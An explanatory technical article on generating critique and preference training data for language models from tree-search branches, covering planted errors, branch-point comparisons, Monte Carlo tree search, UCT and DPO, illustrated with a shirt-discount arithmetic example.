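# Critique data built automatically from branching reasoning paths

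## What is critique training data, and why take it from branching solutions?

Critique training data consist of worked solutions, each paired with a critique, a short text that names the solution's faults. A language model trained on these pairs learns to critique solutions it has not seen before. People write critiques slowly and at some expense, so since 2024 several research groups have had language models write them instead. In one method, a model continues a partial solution in several ways, some ending in the right answer and others in a wrong one. A second model then compares a good continuation with a bad one and writes down what went wrong in the bad one.

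Suppose a language model has to work out the price of a $40 shirt after a 25% discount and then 10% tax. It calculates that the discount is $10, so the sale price is $30. From there, in one solution it adds 10% of $30, which is $3, and reaches the correct answer, $33. In another it adds 10% of the original $40, which is $4, and reaches $34, which is wrong because the tax applies to the sale price.

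| Term | Meaning | In the shirt problem |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | The model writes intermediate results before its answer | "25% of 40 is 10, so the sale price is 30" is one step |
| Actor model | The model that solves the problem and later revises its solution | It writes the lines that lead to 33 or to 34 |
| Outcome label | A mark of right or wrong based only on the final answer | 33 is right, 34 is wrong |
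| Preference pair | Two continuations with a mark on the better one, for use in training | "10% of 30 is 3" ranks above "10% of 40 is 4" |
| Process reward model | A model that scores each step instead of only the final answer | High score for the discount step, low score for the faulty tax step |
| Critique | A short text that names the faults in a solution | "The tax applies to the sale price, not to the original price" |
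| Annotator model | The model that writes the critiques used as training data, usually with a correct solution at hand | It sees both solutions and writes the sentence above |
| Critic model | The model trained to read a solution and say what is wrong | It sees only the solution ending in 34 and has to find the fault alone |
| Refinement | The actor's rewriting of its solution after reading a critique | It recomputes the tax as 3 and answers 33 |

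The annotator model and the critic model both produce critiques, but from different inputs. The annotator is given a wrong solution and a right one and explains why they diverge, which is fairly easy. The critic has the harder task of finding the fault in a solution whose answer nobody has checked. The annotator's critiques serve as training examples for the critic.

### Why critics are worth training

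Developers train many language models on human judgements of their answers, which works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied how a model could help with the judging. They trained models on human-written critiques of summaries, then showed the models' own critiques to people who were looking for flaws. These people found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. On summaries that other people had written to mislead, they also found the intended flaw 50% more often. This kind of work, called scalable oversight, assumes that checking a criticism takes less skill than coming up with it. That is true in the shirt example, where anyone can confirm the mistake in seconds once somebody points to the tax base.

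Saunders and colleagues also compared how well their models could detect flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws. They found no clear trend that explanation caught up with detection as models grew. Making models larger may therefore not be enough to produce good critics, which is a reason to train for critique directly.

Critics can also help the actor without human help. *Critique-RL* (2025) compares two uses of reinforcement learning (training by reward) with the same 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Training a critic for a fixed actor gave accuracy 8.62 points higher than training the actor directly. Part of that gap presumably comes from the second attempt that a critique allows. The advantage was 1.88 points over SCoRe, a method that trains the actor to correct its own first attempt.

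### What human labels cost

Labels on individual steps give a model more information than labels on final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, and trained a process reward model on the labels. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, that model picked a correct solution out of 100 candidates 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained on outcome labels did so 63.8% of the time, though the two training sets differed in size and make-up.

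Human labellers gave 800,000 step labels to 75,000 solutions, or about eleven per solution. Because human labelling was expensive, Lightman and colleagues used their largest trained model in place of the labellers to test variations of the method.

Written critiques take longer than those labels, which were only clicks. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid programmers reviewed code, and the median critique took around fifty minutes. At that pace, writing 76,000 critiques would take more than 63,000 hours. Critiquing school mathematics is surely faster than reviewing code, but even a tenth of that time would be more than 6,300 hours.

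Paid annotators also don't always agree. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, three annotators independently looked for the first wrong step in each solution, with extra annotators added where labels were missing or in conflict. The project still discarded about 15% of the material. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that as problems get harder, annotators may mark valid steps as wrong because they cannot follow them.

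*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses Math-Shepherd, an automatically labelled dataset, to describe a way to score steps without people. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, a language model completes it several times, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the step's score. Completions from "the sale price is 30" will mostly reach $33, while those from "10% of 40 is 4" mostly will not. The drop in score flags the tax step, but the actor still needs a written critique explaining that the tax belongs on the sale price.

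### Planting errors in correct solutions

The simplest way to produce critiques automatically is to have a strong model insert an error into a correct solution and record what it changed. Because the error is known in advance, the critique is easy to write. In *Critic-V*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o insert false details into answers about images. More recently, *FormalRx* (2026) describes a set of 52,521 faulty translations of mathematics into formal code, built by having Claude Sonnet 4 inject errors from a fixed list of types.

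However, the actor may never make these mistakes itself. For example, a saboteur might change a step in the shirt solution to "25% of 40 is 12", but a competent actor rarely gets that arithmetic wrong and is more likely to apply the tax to the wrong amount.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on planted errors carries over to real ones. They took correct solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles and, in a fifth of them, planted one to four wrong steps. After each wrong step, they inserted a note that it was wrong, followed by the correct step. Three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, learned to produce both the note and the correction.

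The planted errors were good imitations of real ones. Wu and colleagues modelled them on mistakes that language models had made, and for multiplication they found that between 95.3% and 99.0% of the real errors appeared exactly among 10,000 planted alternatives for the same step. Even so, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted multiplication errors but only 20% of the errors from a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. Qwen2.5's recognition of multiplication errors fell only from 100% to 78%, but its rate of successful correction dropped from 99% to 40%. On Sudoku its recognition fell from 94% to 8%, though this result is less telling than Gemma's because nobody had measured how well the planted Sudoku errors covered the real ones.

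This is strong evidence about models that correct themselves in the middle of a solution. It is weaker evidence about critics, because reading another model's finished solution is a different task, and Wu and colleagues did not train a separate model to do it.

Other studies also find that planted errors differ from real ones, but they disagree on which are easier to catch. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines a system that holds back doubtful answers to database questions. Checks by a judge model held back 70–90% of answers with a planted error, while the system held back only 43.7% of the model's real wrong answers. At least a third of the untouched control answers were also held back, so the planted-error figure overstates how well errors were detected. In *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for tracing faults in data pipelines, real incidents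 were easier. GPT-5 ranked the right cause first in 70% of runs on ten real incidents and in 43% of the planted cases. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, but the planted and real faults came from entirely different families. A critic trained on planted errors may therefore learn from errors that are too easy, too hard, or irrelevant to the real ones, and the training set alone isn't enough to tell which.

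### Comparing two complete solutions

Real errors are easy to collect by having the actor solve each problem many times, since some attempts fail. The annotator model then receives a failed attempt together with a correct solution and explains what went wrong. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) used this method as one of several sources of critiques in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, with GPT-4o as the annotator. They noted that the quality of these critiques depends heavily on the annotator's expertise.

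Suppose the correct solution to the shirt problem adds the tax first, so 40 times 1.10 is 44, and 44 times 0.75 is 33. The wrong solution runs 30, then 4, then 34. Every intermediate number differs between the two. An annotator that treats each difference as a fault will object to the correct $30 and may never get to the mistaken $4. To find the real mistake, it has to understand both methods and check each line, and then the correct solution helps very little. A model that can do this reliably was probably a decent critic before training. The faulty step is also easier to miss when a solution has ten or twenty steps instead of three.

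### Comparing only what follows the split

The two solutions from the beginning of this section both reach $30. One then adds 10% of $30 and gets $33, while the other adds 10% of $40 and gets $34. The step up to $30 is their shared prefix, and the point where they diverge is the branch point. After the branch point, the solutions differ in only one way, and in this example that difference is the error.

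*MMC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) turned this into a procedure for problems with images and text. The actor is a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text. It explores each problem one short step at a time, and the partial solutions form a search tree. A correct path through the tree serves as the reference path. For every path that ends in a wrong answer, the procedure finds the last node that the wrong path shares with the reference path, and the annotator writes a critique by comparing the two branches below that node.

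Liu and colleagues present this as an answer to both earlier problems. The errors come from the actor's own attempts, so nobody has to guess what kind of mistake it makes. They also argue that the comparison is narrow enough for a fairly weak model, so they used the 7-billion-parameter actor itself as the annotator instead of GPT-4o. Another reason they avoided a stronger annotator was that its critiques might include its own solutions to the problems, and the critic would then learn answers as well as how to find errors.

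It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from comparing branches rather than complete solutions. The ablations in *MMC* test whether it helps to train on the critiques, to filter them, and to have the critic also predict a correctness score. None of them has the same annotator compare complete solutions, which would settle the question.

The recipe also needs problems with known answers, because the procedure can identify which path went wrong only by checking the final answer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), similarly concludes that tree search in general works best where the final result can be checked reliably, as in mathematics or in programs that come with tests.

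### From human critics to branches

Most of the parts of this method existed before 2025. The critic models of 2022 learned from texts that people wrote. CriticGPT, the code critic that McAleese and colleagues trained in 2024, still learned from people, who inserted most of the bugs and ranked the critiques. *Can We Further Elicit Reasoning in LLMs?* (October 2024) trained critic models on pairs of alternatives from a tree search, but those critics rate possible next steps and write no explanations.

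A month later, Xi and colleagues came close to the branching method. One of their procedures keeps the opening steps of a correct solution and has the actor redo the rest with more randomness until it goes wrong, which produces a right and a wrong solution that share a prefix. Five months later, *MMC* added a search tree, which supplies many such pairs per problem, and an annotator to compare the branches.

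Some critique data still relied on human labels. In the same month as *MMC*, *SPC* (2025) described a step critic that began from the labels of Lightman and colleagues. One model wrote long critiques of the labelled steps, GPT-4 shortened them, and the human labels were used to select about 21,800 to keep.

By 2026 several groups were using critiques directly in the actor's training instead of building a separate critic. *CATPO* (Singh, Dahiya and Goyal, 2026) deals with search trees in which every branch fails, leaving no reference path. The actor criticises its own partial solution at the shallowest point where all continuations fail, then adds new continuations to the tree. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 37.5%, compared with 35.6% for the same tree method without these changes, but *CATPO* also reweights the trees, which may account for part of the gain.

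*AudioRSI* (2026) applies the comparison to audio by having a model judge its own reasoning against a reference path, with the recording in its input. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), a model criticises its failed solutions using a verified derivation, and the part that the critique marks as faulty guides training. The pilot used four logic puzzles, each of which the model had failed in all 64 attempts. In a single run of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning solved one puzzle, apparently by chance, and training with critiques solved two of the other three.

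## How does a search find solutions that begin alike and end differently?

Two independent attempts at a problem often differ from the first line on, if only in wording, so sampling complete solutions yields few pairs with a long shared prefix. For *MMC*, Liu and colleagues get such pairs by building a search tree with Monte Carlo tree search, a method first developed for games. A game program can judge a position by playing it out many times and counting the wins. Here the position is a partial solution, and a win is a correct final answer.

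### Growing the tree

Each node of the tree holds the steps so far, a visit count N and a value V. The search repeats four phases, which *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes for Monte Carlo tree search in general. In *MMC* they work as follows.

1. Selection: the search starts at the problem and moves down the tree, always to the child with the highest value, until it reaches a node without children.
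2. Expansion: the actor writes n alternative next steps for that node. Each has at most 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is enough for one short calculation. The temperature, a setting for how random the actor's output is, stays at 0.7.
3. Simulation: from each new node, the actor finishes the solution m times. Each of these rollouts scores 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't.
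4. Backpropagation: the new node's value goes into the running average of every node above it, and each of those nodes gains one visit.

The value of a new node is the mean score of its rollouts:

V = (number of rollouts with the right answer) / m

A node above it, with value V_old and visit count N_old, then changes to:

V_new = (V_old × N_old + V) / (N_old + 1)

Suppose that in the shirt problem the actor writes three steps at each node (n = 3) and completes each of them four times (m = 4). After two expansions the tree might look like this, with the value from each node's own rollouts on the right:

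```
$40 shirt, 25% off, then 10% tax
├── "25% of 40 is 10, so the sale price is 30"   3 of 4 right   0.75
│   ├── "10% of 30 is 3"                         4 of 4 right   1.00
│   ├── "Now add the tax to the sale price"      3 of 4 right   0.75
│   └── "10% of 40 is 4"                         0 of 4 right   0.00
├── "Tax first: 40 × 1.10 is 44"                 2 of 4 right   0.50
└── "25% off and 10% tax make 15% off"           0 of 4 right   0.00
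```

The discount step starts with a value of 0.75. *MMC* doesn't give the starting visit count, so this example counts the step's own rollouts as one visit. The child with value 0 lowers the average to 0.375, and the child with value 0.75 raises it to 0.5 after three visits. The value of 1 from "10% of 30 is 3" then raises the average to (0.5 × 3 + 1) / 4 = 0.625.

That is still the highest value directly below the problem, so the next round goes through the discount step again to "10% of 30 is 3", and the actor continues from there. The search stops once it selects a node that contains the end of a solution or exceeds a length limit. Here, it ends with "30 + 3 is 33".

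### Cutting out the two branches

The path that the search finally selects becomes the reference path if its answer is right. To find where an incorrect path branches off from it, a program follows both paths from the problem until they stop sharing nodes. The two branches begin below the last shared node.

The small tree leads to at least three mistakes, and all of them can end in $34:

- After the sale price of $30, the actor adds 10% of $40. This path leaves the reference path at the discount step, so each branch is only a line or two long.
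- The actor merges the two percentages into "15% off". This path leaves at the very start, and the two solutions share nothing but the problem.
- The actor adds the tax first and gets $44, then subtracts 25% of the original $40. This path also leaves at the start.

The tax-first mistake shows a weakness of using one reference path per tree. Half of the rollouts from "40 × 1.10 is 44" succeed, and any of the successful ones would share the $44 step with the failed solution. The procedure instead compares the failure with the discount-first reference, so the annotator gets two complete solutions that use different methods, which is the harder comparison the tree was supposed to replace. Liu and colleagues don't report how long the shared prefixes are, so it's hard to tell how many of their comparisons are as local as the $30 example.

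*Branch2Skill* (2026), a method for extracting reusable skills from reasoning trees, compares only siblings along one retained path. Siblings share a parent, so they first differ at a known depth.

Other methods choose the reference solution differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Contrasts*, present CRPS, in which a stronger model compares right and wrong solutions from a tree and writes a new one to train on. They use the shortest correct solution as the reference and break ties by the highest node value. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SIGMA*, take the path with the highest cumulative value and have a language model improve each step by comparing it with its siblings. This path need not be correct, and in one of their examples, an algebra problem with the answer 3,840, it ends in 4,096. *MMC* excludes such references because it requires a right answer.

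Where the branch point falls also depends on how solutions are divided into steps. A limit of 30 tokens per step can cut an equation in half. For CRPS, Liu, Chen and colleagues instead split solutions at line breaks, numbered steps and words such as "therefore", but never inside a formula, and kept each step to at most 256 tokens. In preliminary tests, the model they used to compare solutions found the point of divergence with 92% accuracy using these steps, compared with 64% when each sentence was a step.

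In a tree, the program can look up the last shared node, but it doesn't compare what the steps mean. "Now add the tax to the sale price" and "10% of 30 is 3" are separate nodes, although both apply the tax to the right amount. If a rollout from the vaguer step later goes wrong, the program still places the branch point above that step, even though the mistake is further down.

### Where the search goes next

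Liu and colleagues describe their search as a balance between exploitation (returning to steps that have worked) and exploration (trying steps with few visits so far). But their selection formula contains only the value, so it doesn't favour rarely visited steps. Variety must come from the actor's random sampling, the n alternatives at each node and the rollouts.

Ren and colleagues use a rule called UCT (upper confidence bound for trees), which adds a bonus for neglected steps. It picks the child with the highest score on this formula:

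V_child + c × sqrt(ln N_parent / N_child)

The constant c sets the weight of exploration. A child's bonus shrinks when the search visits that child and grows slowly when the search visits its siblings instead.

In the shirt tree, the discount step now has a value of 0.625 after four visits. The tax-first step has a value of 0.5 and the "15% off" step has a value of 0, each after one visit. Their parent has six visits. Liu, Chen and colleagues also use UCT for CRPS, with c = 1.4, which gives the discount step a score of 1.56, the tax-first step 2.37 and the "15% off" step 1.87. UCT would therefore expand the tax-first step next, whereas *MMC*'s formula would select the discount step again.

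Over more rounds, the difference in visits reduces the bonus, so the values matter more. *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes a similar exploration term that leads the search to try all options at first and only the best in the long run.

*MMC*'s search can still switch to a different step. If poor results had pulled the discount step below 0.5, the next round would have entered the tax-first step. But the search won't enter a step with a value of 0 once one of its siblings has had a successful rollout, because that sibling's average can never fall to 0. The search can therefore miss useful steps by bad luck. If one in five completions from a step succeed, all four rollouts will fail about 41% of the time.

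These rules matter for critique data because they change the mix of errors. Every node on *MMC*'s favoured path has n − 1 siblings, so the search can collect slips at each stage of the actor's preferred method. It reveals much less about other methods, such as the one that starts with tax, where the tax-first step gets four rollouts and no children. UCT would expand that step and find mistakes specific to it.

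UCT would also return to steps that are already wrong, which helps less. Every solution that continues from "10% of 40 is 4" leaves the reference path at the same place and for the same reason. As long as there is only one reference path, any new tax-first mistakes will leave it at the start, so the added variety would come with longer, harder comparisons. Neither *MMC* nor *SIGMA* tests one rule against the other, so this argument is based only on how the formulas work.

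A selection rule can do little if the alternatives are nearly identical. At the last step of the algebra example in *SIGMA*, all three siblings give the product as 4,096, so they offer no contrast. The actor had already made a mistake at an earlier step, where it turned the conditions of the problem into the wrong equations. The multiplication is also wrong, since the selected path multiplies 8 × 8 × 8 × 16, which is 8,192.

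*DeepSearch* (2025), which builds tree search into reinforcement learning, makes the related argument that a model sampling without a tree quickly settles into likely solutions that resemble one another. To avoid this, its search picks nodes by their quality, uncertainty and depth.

### Which wrong solutions to compare

*MMC* compares every incorrect path with the reference path. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether paths include rollouts or only solutions made entirely of tree nodes. Rollouts probably count, because the search stops at the first finished node it selects, and by then the tree itself holds few complete solutions.

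Using every path has the advantage of making common mistakes appear often in the data. It can also produce many near-identical critiques when the actor repeats a mistake across rollouts, and Liu and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates.

CRPS samples wrong solutions in proportion to their visit counts. If three wrong solutions have counts of 6, 3 and 1, it picks them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Liu, Chen and colleagues reason that many visits to a wrong path mean the actor favored it, so its error is systematic rather than random.

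Visit counts are an imperfect measure of which errors the actor is most likely to make, though. When a wrong path shares its first several steps with a correct one, many of the visits to the shared nodes may come from the correct path. If the count adds up visits along the whole path, as the term "accumulated visit count" suggests, the sampling will favour solutions that go wrong late. That may be useful, since late mistakes leave less text to compare, but they aren't necessarily the most likely ones.

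Liu, Chen and colleagues tested their sampling against random contrasts. The model they trained on the resulting solutions averaged 50.4% with their sampling and 48.3% with random contrasts. This is decent evidence that the choice of wrong solutions matters, but they trained a solver, and a critic might respond differently.

Another way to find tempting errors is to look at the step before the failure. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) prioritizes rollouts that start from a partial solution with a value near 1 and still end in a wrong answer. In the shirt tree, a failure after "the sale price is 30" would rank above one after "15% off", because most completions from $30 succeed. This criterion selects mistakes made from a promising partial solution, which is roughly what a local critique needs.

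### Problems that yield no pair

A problem yields a pair only if the actor solves it at least once and fails at least once. Suppose the actor has a probability p of solving a problem and makes k independent attempts. The chance of getting both outcomes is:

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

If the actor solves a problem half the time, ten attempts will include both a correct and an incorrect solution in 99.8% of cases. At a success rate of 95% or 5%, that drops to 40%, and a hundred attempts would raise it to about 99%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because they assume independent attempts and many rollouts in a tree share their opening steps.

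The dataset will therefore lean towards problems that are moderately difficult for the actor that produced it. It leaves out problems the actor never solves, although those are where the actor most needs a critic. *MMC*'s definition of the reference path can exclude a few more, because it requires the finally selected path to be correct, and a correct rollout elsewhere in the tree isn't enough.

*Dyve* (2025), a method for training a model to verify individual steps, keeps a pool of rollouts only from partial solutions whose estimated value lies strictly between 0 and 1. This excludes partial solutions that always succeed or always fail.

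Problems with only correct solutions can still be useful. *MMC* keeps correct solutions as examples that need no correction. CRPS can compare the shortest correct solution with a longer one, which yields advice about efficiency rather than about an error.

Problems with only wrong solutions are harder to use because there is no correct branch to show what the next step should have been. For these problems, *Branch2Skill* retains the strongest failed path, and *DeepSearch* selects the wrong solution with the lowest entropy, meaning the one where the model was most certain of its words. In *CATPO*, the actor criticises its own work at the shallowest point where every child has a value below 0.05.

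Without answers that a program can check, the search cannot score rollouts or assign values to nodes, so it has no basis for choosing which paths to explore. Liu, Chen and colleagues list mathematics, logic puzzles and code as suitable for CRPS, and creative writing, summaries and dialogue as difficult. They check mathematics with software that recognises equivalent answers, such as a fraction and the matching decimal, and they check code by running tests.

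A checkable answer can be too easy to guess. An actor that guesses at random on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, so a step that ruins the reasoning can still have a value of 0.25, or 0.5 on a true/false question. Liu and colleagues left out most multiple-choice and true/false questions because such questions "often introduce inconsistencies", and guessing is a likely cause. Liu, Chen and colleagues applied CRPS to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and found that some solutions reached the correct answer through invented reasoning.

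### What the search costs

Most of the computation goes to rollouts. A 300-token solution might have ten steps of 30 tokens, with three alternatives per node and four rollouts for each alternative. Even if the search goes straight down the tree, the actor generates 900 tokens of steps and 16,200 tokens of rollouts. The total for one problem is 17,100 tokens, as much text as 57 complete solutions, so ten thousand problems would take 171 million tokens.

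Shortening the steps to 15 tokens would roughly double the tokens the same search needs, to 35,100. Wei and colleagues note in their survey that finer steps allow more precise guidance but increase branching and computation. For mathematics, they give typical ranges of 16 to 128 rollouts and depths of 8 to 20. The 30-token example is within both ranges, with 108 rollouts and ten levels.

Wei and colleagues also propose a rough formula for the computation per problem. It multiplies a model's parameters by the tokens it processes and by two, does the same for any model that evaluates the steps, and adds the computation used to check answers. In their example, with a 7-billion-parameter model generating the solutions, a search takes about 240 trillion operations, compared with 4.2 trillion for a single solution. They propose reporting computation this way because published results often mix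 up the effects of model size, evaluation, checking and hardware, which makes methods hard to compare.

CRPS uses extra computation to produce its data but can save computation in later fine-tuning. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning takes 10 GPU hours on their 30,000 examples and 192 hours on a conventional set of 590,000. They estimate that the savings offset the extra computation after training two models. If so, producing the data takes at most 364 extra GPU hours, or about a minute and a half for each of their roughly 15,000 problems. They don't list the search hours separately, so the estimate is hard to check.

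*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* describes a binary search that finds an error in an existing solution with less computation. The actor first generates several completions from the solution's midpoint. If some succeed, the first error probably comes later, and if all fail, it probably comes earlier, so each test halves the steps left to search. In one illustration, three tests place the error at the seventh step. The successful completions share a prefix with the wrong solution, so they could also supply pairs without a full tree.

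Liu and colleagues do not report enough to calculate how much compute *MMC* actually used. The table lists its main settings alongside those of the other two methods.

| Setting | MMC | SIGMA | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor in the search | Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
| Selection rule | Highest value | UCT | UCT, c = 1.4 |
| Alternatives per node | Not reported | 3 | Up to 3 |
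| Rollouts | m per new node, m not reported | Not reported | 10 per problem |
| Maximum depth | Not reported | 16 steps | 16 steps |
| Size of the training set | Not reported | 15,000 to 60,000 | 15,000 to 60,000 |

Liu and colleagues also don't report how many questions they searched or what share yielded a pair. They planned to release the dataset later, which would at least show its size. The unreported m matters most for judging the search, because a value of 0.5 could come from two rollouts or twenty.

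## How do branches become preference pairs and self-correction examples?

The simplest training data from a search tree are preference pairs, which need no written critique because the node values already rank the branches. A program takes two sibling steps, marks the one with the higher value as preferred, and trains the actor to favour it. In the shirt tree, "10% of 30 is 3" (value 1) is preferred over "10% of 40 is 4" (value 0).

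A wrong value does more harm in training than in search. During search, a value only affects where the program looks next on one problem, but training on it changes the actor's weights and so the actor's behaviour on every later problem. Wei and colleagues stress this distinction in their survey.

### Why the shared prefix cancels

Most methods of this kind use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the actor directly on the pairs. Earlier methods first trained a reward model on the pairs, then trained the actor to score well on that model.

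Write π(y | x) for the probability that the actor writes solution y to problem x, and π_ref(y | x) for the same probability in a frozen copy from before training. For a preferred solution y_w and a rejected solution y_l, the loss is:

L = −log σ(β × h)

h = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the actor stays to the frozen copy. Training raises h, which makes the preferred solution more probable relative to the rejected one.

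Now let both solutions start with the same prefix p, after which one continues with a and the other with b. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a solution is the probability of its prefix times the probability of the rest:

log π(p, a | x) = log π(p | x) + log π(a | x, p)

log π(p, b | x) = log π(p | x) + log π(b | x, p)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the prefix term:

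log π(p, a | x) − log π(p, b | x) = log π(a | x, p) − log π(b | x, p)

The probability of the shared steps also cancels for the frozen copy, so h depends only on the text after the branch point. If the actor writes the $30 step with probability 0.5, then the right tax step with probability 0.3 or the wrong one with probability 0.2, the two solutions have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10. Their ratio is 1.5, the same as 0.3 to 0.2. The loss neither rewards nor penalises the discount step, but that step's probability can still drift because the same weights produce every token.

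Any identical opening text cancels, regardless of where the tree branches. Both tax steps begin with "10% of", so those words cancel too, and the first token that matters is 30 or 40. A shared opening in two complete solutions cancels in the same way. Pairs of single steps also leave out everything after the step, so a clumsy sentence near the end of a correct solution has no effect.

Even with step-level pairs, DPO can lower its loss while making the right step less likely. Suppose training moves the probability of the right tax step from 0.3 to 0.4 and that of the wrong one from 0.2 to 0.1, which gives h = 0.98. Moving them to 0.2 and 0.02 instead gives h = 1.90 and a lower loss. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that DPO tends to lower the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones. The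 survey also notes that DPO cannot explore beyond the pairs it receives.

### Choosing which siblings to pair

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) pairs the siblings with the highest and lowest values once at each depth, so a tree ten steps deep yields ten pairs. Among the parents at a given depth, the method favors one with many visits whose children differ widely in visits. The values combine the correctness of final answers with the model's confidence in each step. After each round of training, the updated model builds new trees.

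Taking the two extremes gives a clear contrast, but it also favours steps whose estimates were lucky or unlucky. Xie and colleagues allow for wrong labels by giving each pair an estimated chance of being the wrong way round:

α = N_l / (N_w + N_l)

Here N_w and N_l are the visit counts of the preferred and rejected steps. If the preferred step has six visits and the rejected step has two, α is 0.25, and the loss is lowest when σ(β × h) is 0.75 instead of 1. If the rejected step had more visits than the preferred one, the loss would favour the rejected step. That should be uncommon, since the search tends to return to high-valued steps.

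Xie and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 75.9 | 28.9 |
| Step pairs from the initial actor's trees | 79.9 | 31.9 |
| Pairs of whole solutions, resampled each round | 79.7 | 32.9 |
| Step pairs, resampled each round | 80.7 | 32.2 |
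| Step pairs, with correct solutions given to the search | 81.8 | 34.7 |

The figures in the abstract come from the last row. Without correct solutions in the search, step pairs beat pairs of whole solutions by one point on GSM8K and lost by 0.7 points on MATH, which is weak evidence that splitting solutions into steps helps in mathematics. Step pairs led by more on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, with 74.8% against 63.1%, but training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, reached 79.3%.

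Label quality seems to matter more than the length of the compared text. Giving the search access to correct solutions raised the accuracy of the training labels from 81.2% to 97.9%. Without an example answer, the model's confidence in its own work was no better than chance at separating right from wrong on MATH (an AUC of 48.1, where 50 is chance). Seeing one raised the AUC to 76.6.

Resampling each round has a theoretical justification. The trained actor may favour a mistake that the initial actor almost never makes. A fixed dataset sampled from the initial actor will rarely contain that mistake, so training on it cannot correct the problem. Xie and colleagues prove a version of this argument, though in the table resampling adds only 0.8 and 0.3 points.

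Step-DPO, another method from 2024, keeps the correct opening steps of a failed solution and pairs the first wrong step with a correct alternative, as described in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025). It relies on a stronger language model to recognise the mistake, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). For the shirt problem, it would pick the same pair of tax steps as the tree.

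*CPL* (2024) acknowledges that first-error methods may give more accurate preferences but argues that they explore too little of the solution space. Its own method estimates how much better one step is than another and gives larger differences more weight. *TPO* (2024) ranks a whole list of branches instead of choosing two, and adjusts each step's weight by how similar it is to its counterpart. In the shirt tree, pairing only the best and worst branches would leave out "Now add the tax to the sale price", which a ranked list would put second.

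*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how Step-Controlled DPO generates errors from chosen steps onwards, so the position of the branch is known in advance. Xi and colleagues' method of redoing the end of a correct solution works in much the same way.

Later work mostly changed where the labels come from and how many steps they cover. *Full-Step-DPO* trains on every step in a solution, with rewards from an automatically trained process reward model. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses Step-DPO as a component but judges steps with a process reward model trained on sampled completions instead of a stronger language model. For agents, which act over many turns, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes CausalFlow, a method that changes a suspected step to see whether it caused the failure, then keeps the wrong step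 and its validated correction as a pair.

### Training a separate critic on siblings

Sibling pairs can also train separate critics while leaving the actor unchanged. CR-Planner, the system in *Can We Further Elicit Reasoning in LLMs?*, uses GPT-4o as its actor and 8-billion-parameter critics to score possible next steps. Different critics score lines of reasoning, search queries, retrieved documents, and the choice between these activities. In each training pair, the preferred example is the child with the highest score in the tree, and the rejected example is a lower-scoring sibling.

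The critics learn from a pairwise ranking loss, which in its usual form is:

L = −log σ(g(p, a) − g(p, b))

where g is the critic's score. Anything in the score that depends only on the prefix cancels here as well. As a result, these pairs never teach the critic whether a prefix is good, and its scores for steps in unrelated solutions needn't be comparable. CR-Planner avoids the problem by using each critic only to choose among alternatives at one point. The same critic would be a doubtful judge of whether a finished solution is right.

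On 307 programming problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, CR-Planner raised GPT-4o's success rate from 10.10% to 17.59%. Part of the gain came from retrieving textbook passages and similar problems, since the rate was 14.33% without retrieval. On mathematics questions that require theorems, accuracy rose from 39.81% to 53.40%. Using GPT-4o as the critic also improved the results, but less than using the small trained critics did.

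The critics raised scores by 7.49 points when they guided GPT-4o, but by only 4.56 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.61 with Llama 3.1 70B. *Can We Further Elicit Reasoning in LLMs?* suggests this is probably because the critics were trained on GPT-4o's trees. The gains may also have been smaller because the other two models started out weaker, and a critic can only choose from the steps an actor offers.

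### Reinforcement learning on sibling returns

In reinforcement learning, the actor keeps writing new solutions as it trains, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of pairs. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the algorithms PPO and GRPO dominate current practice. GRPO samples several solutions to a problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It therefore penalizes the correct discount step in a failed shirt solution as much as the faulty tax step.

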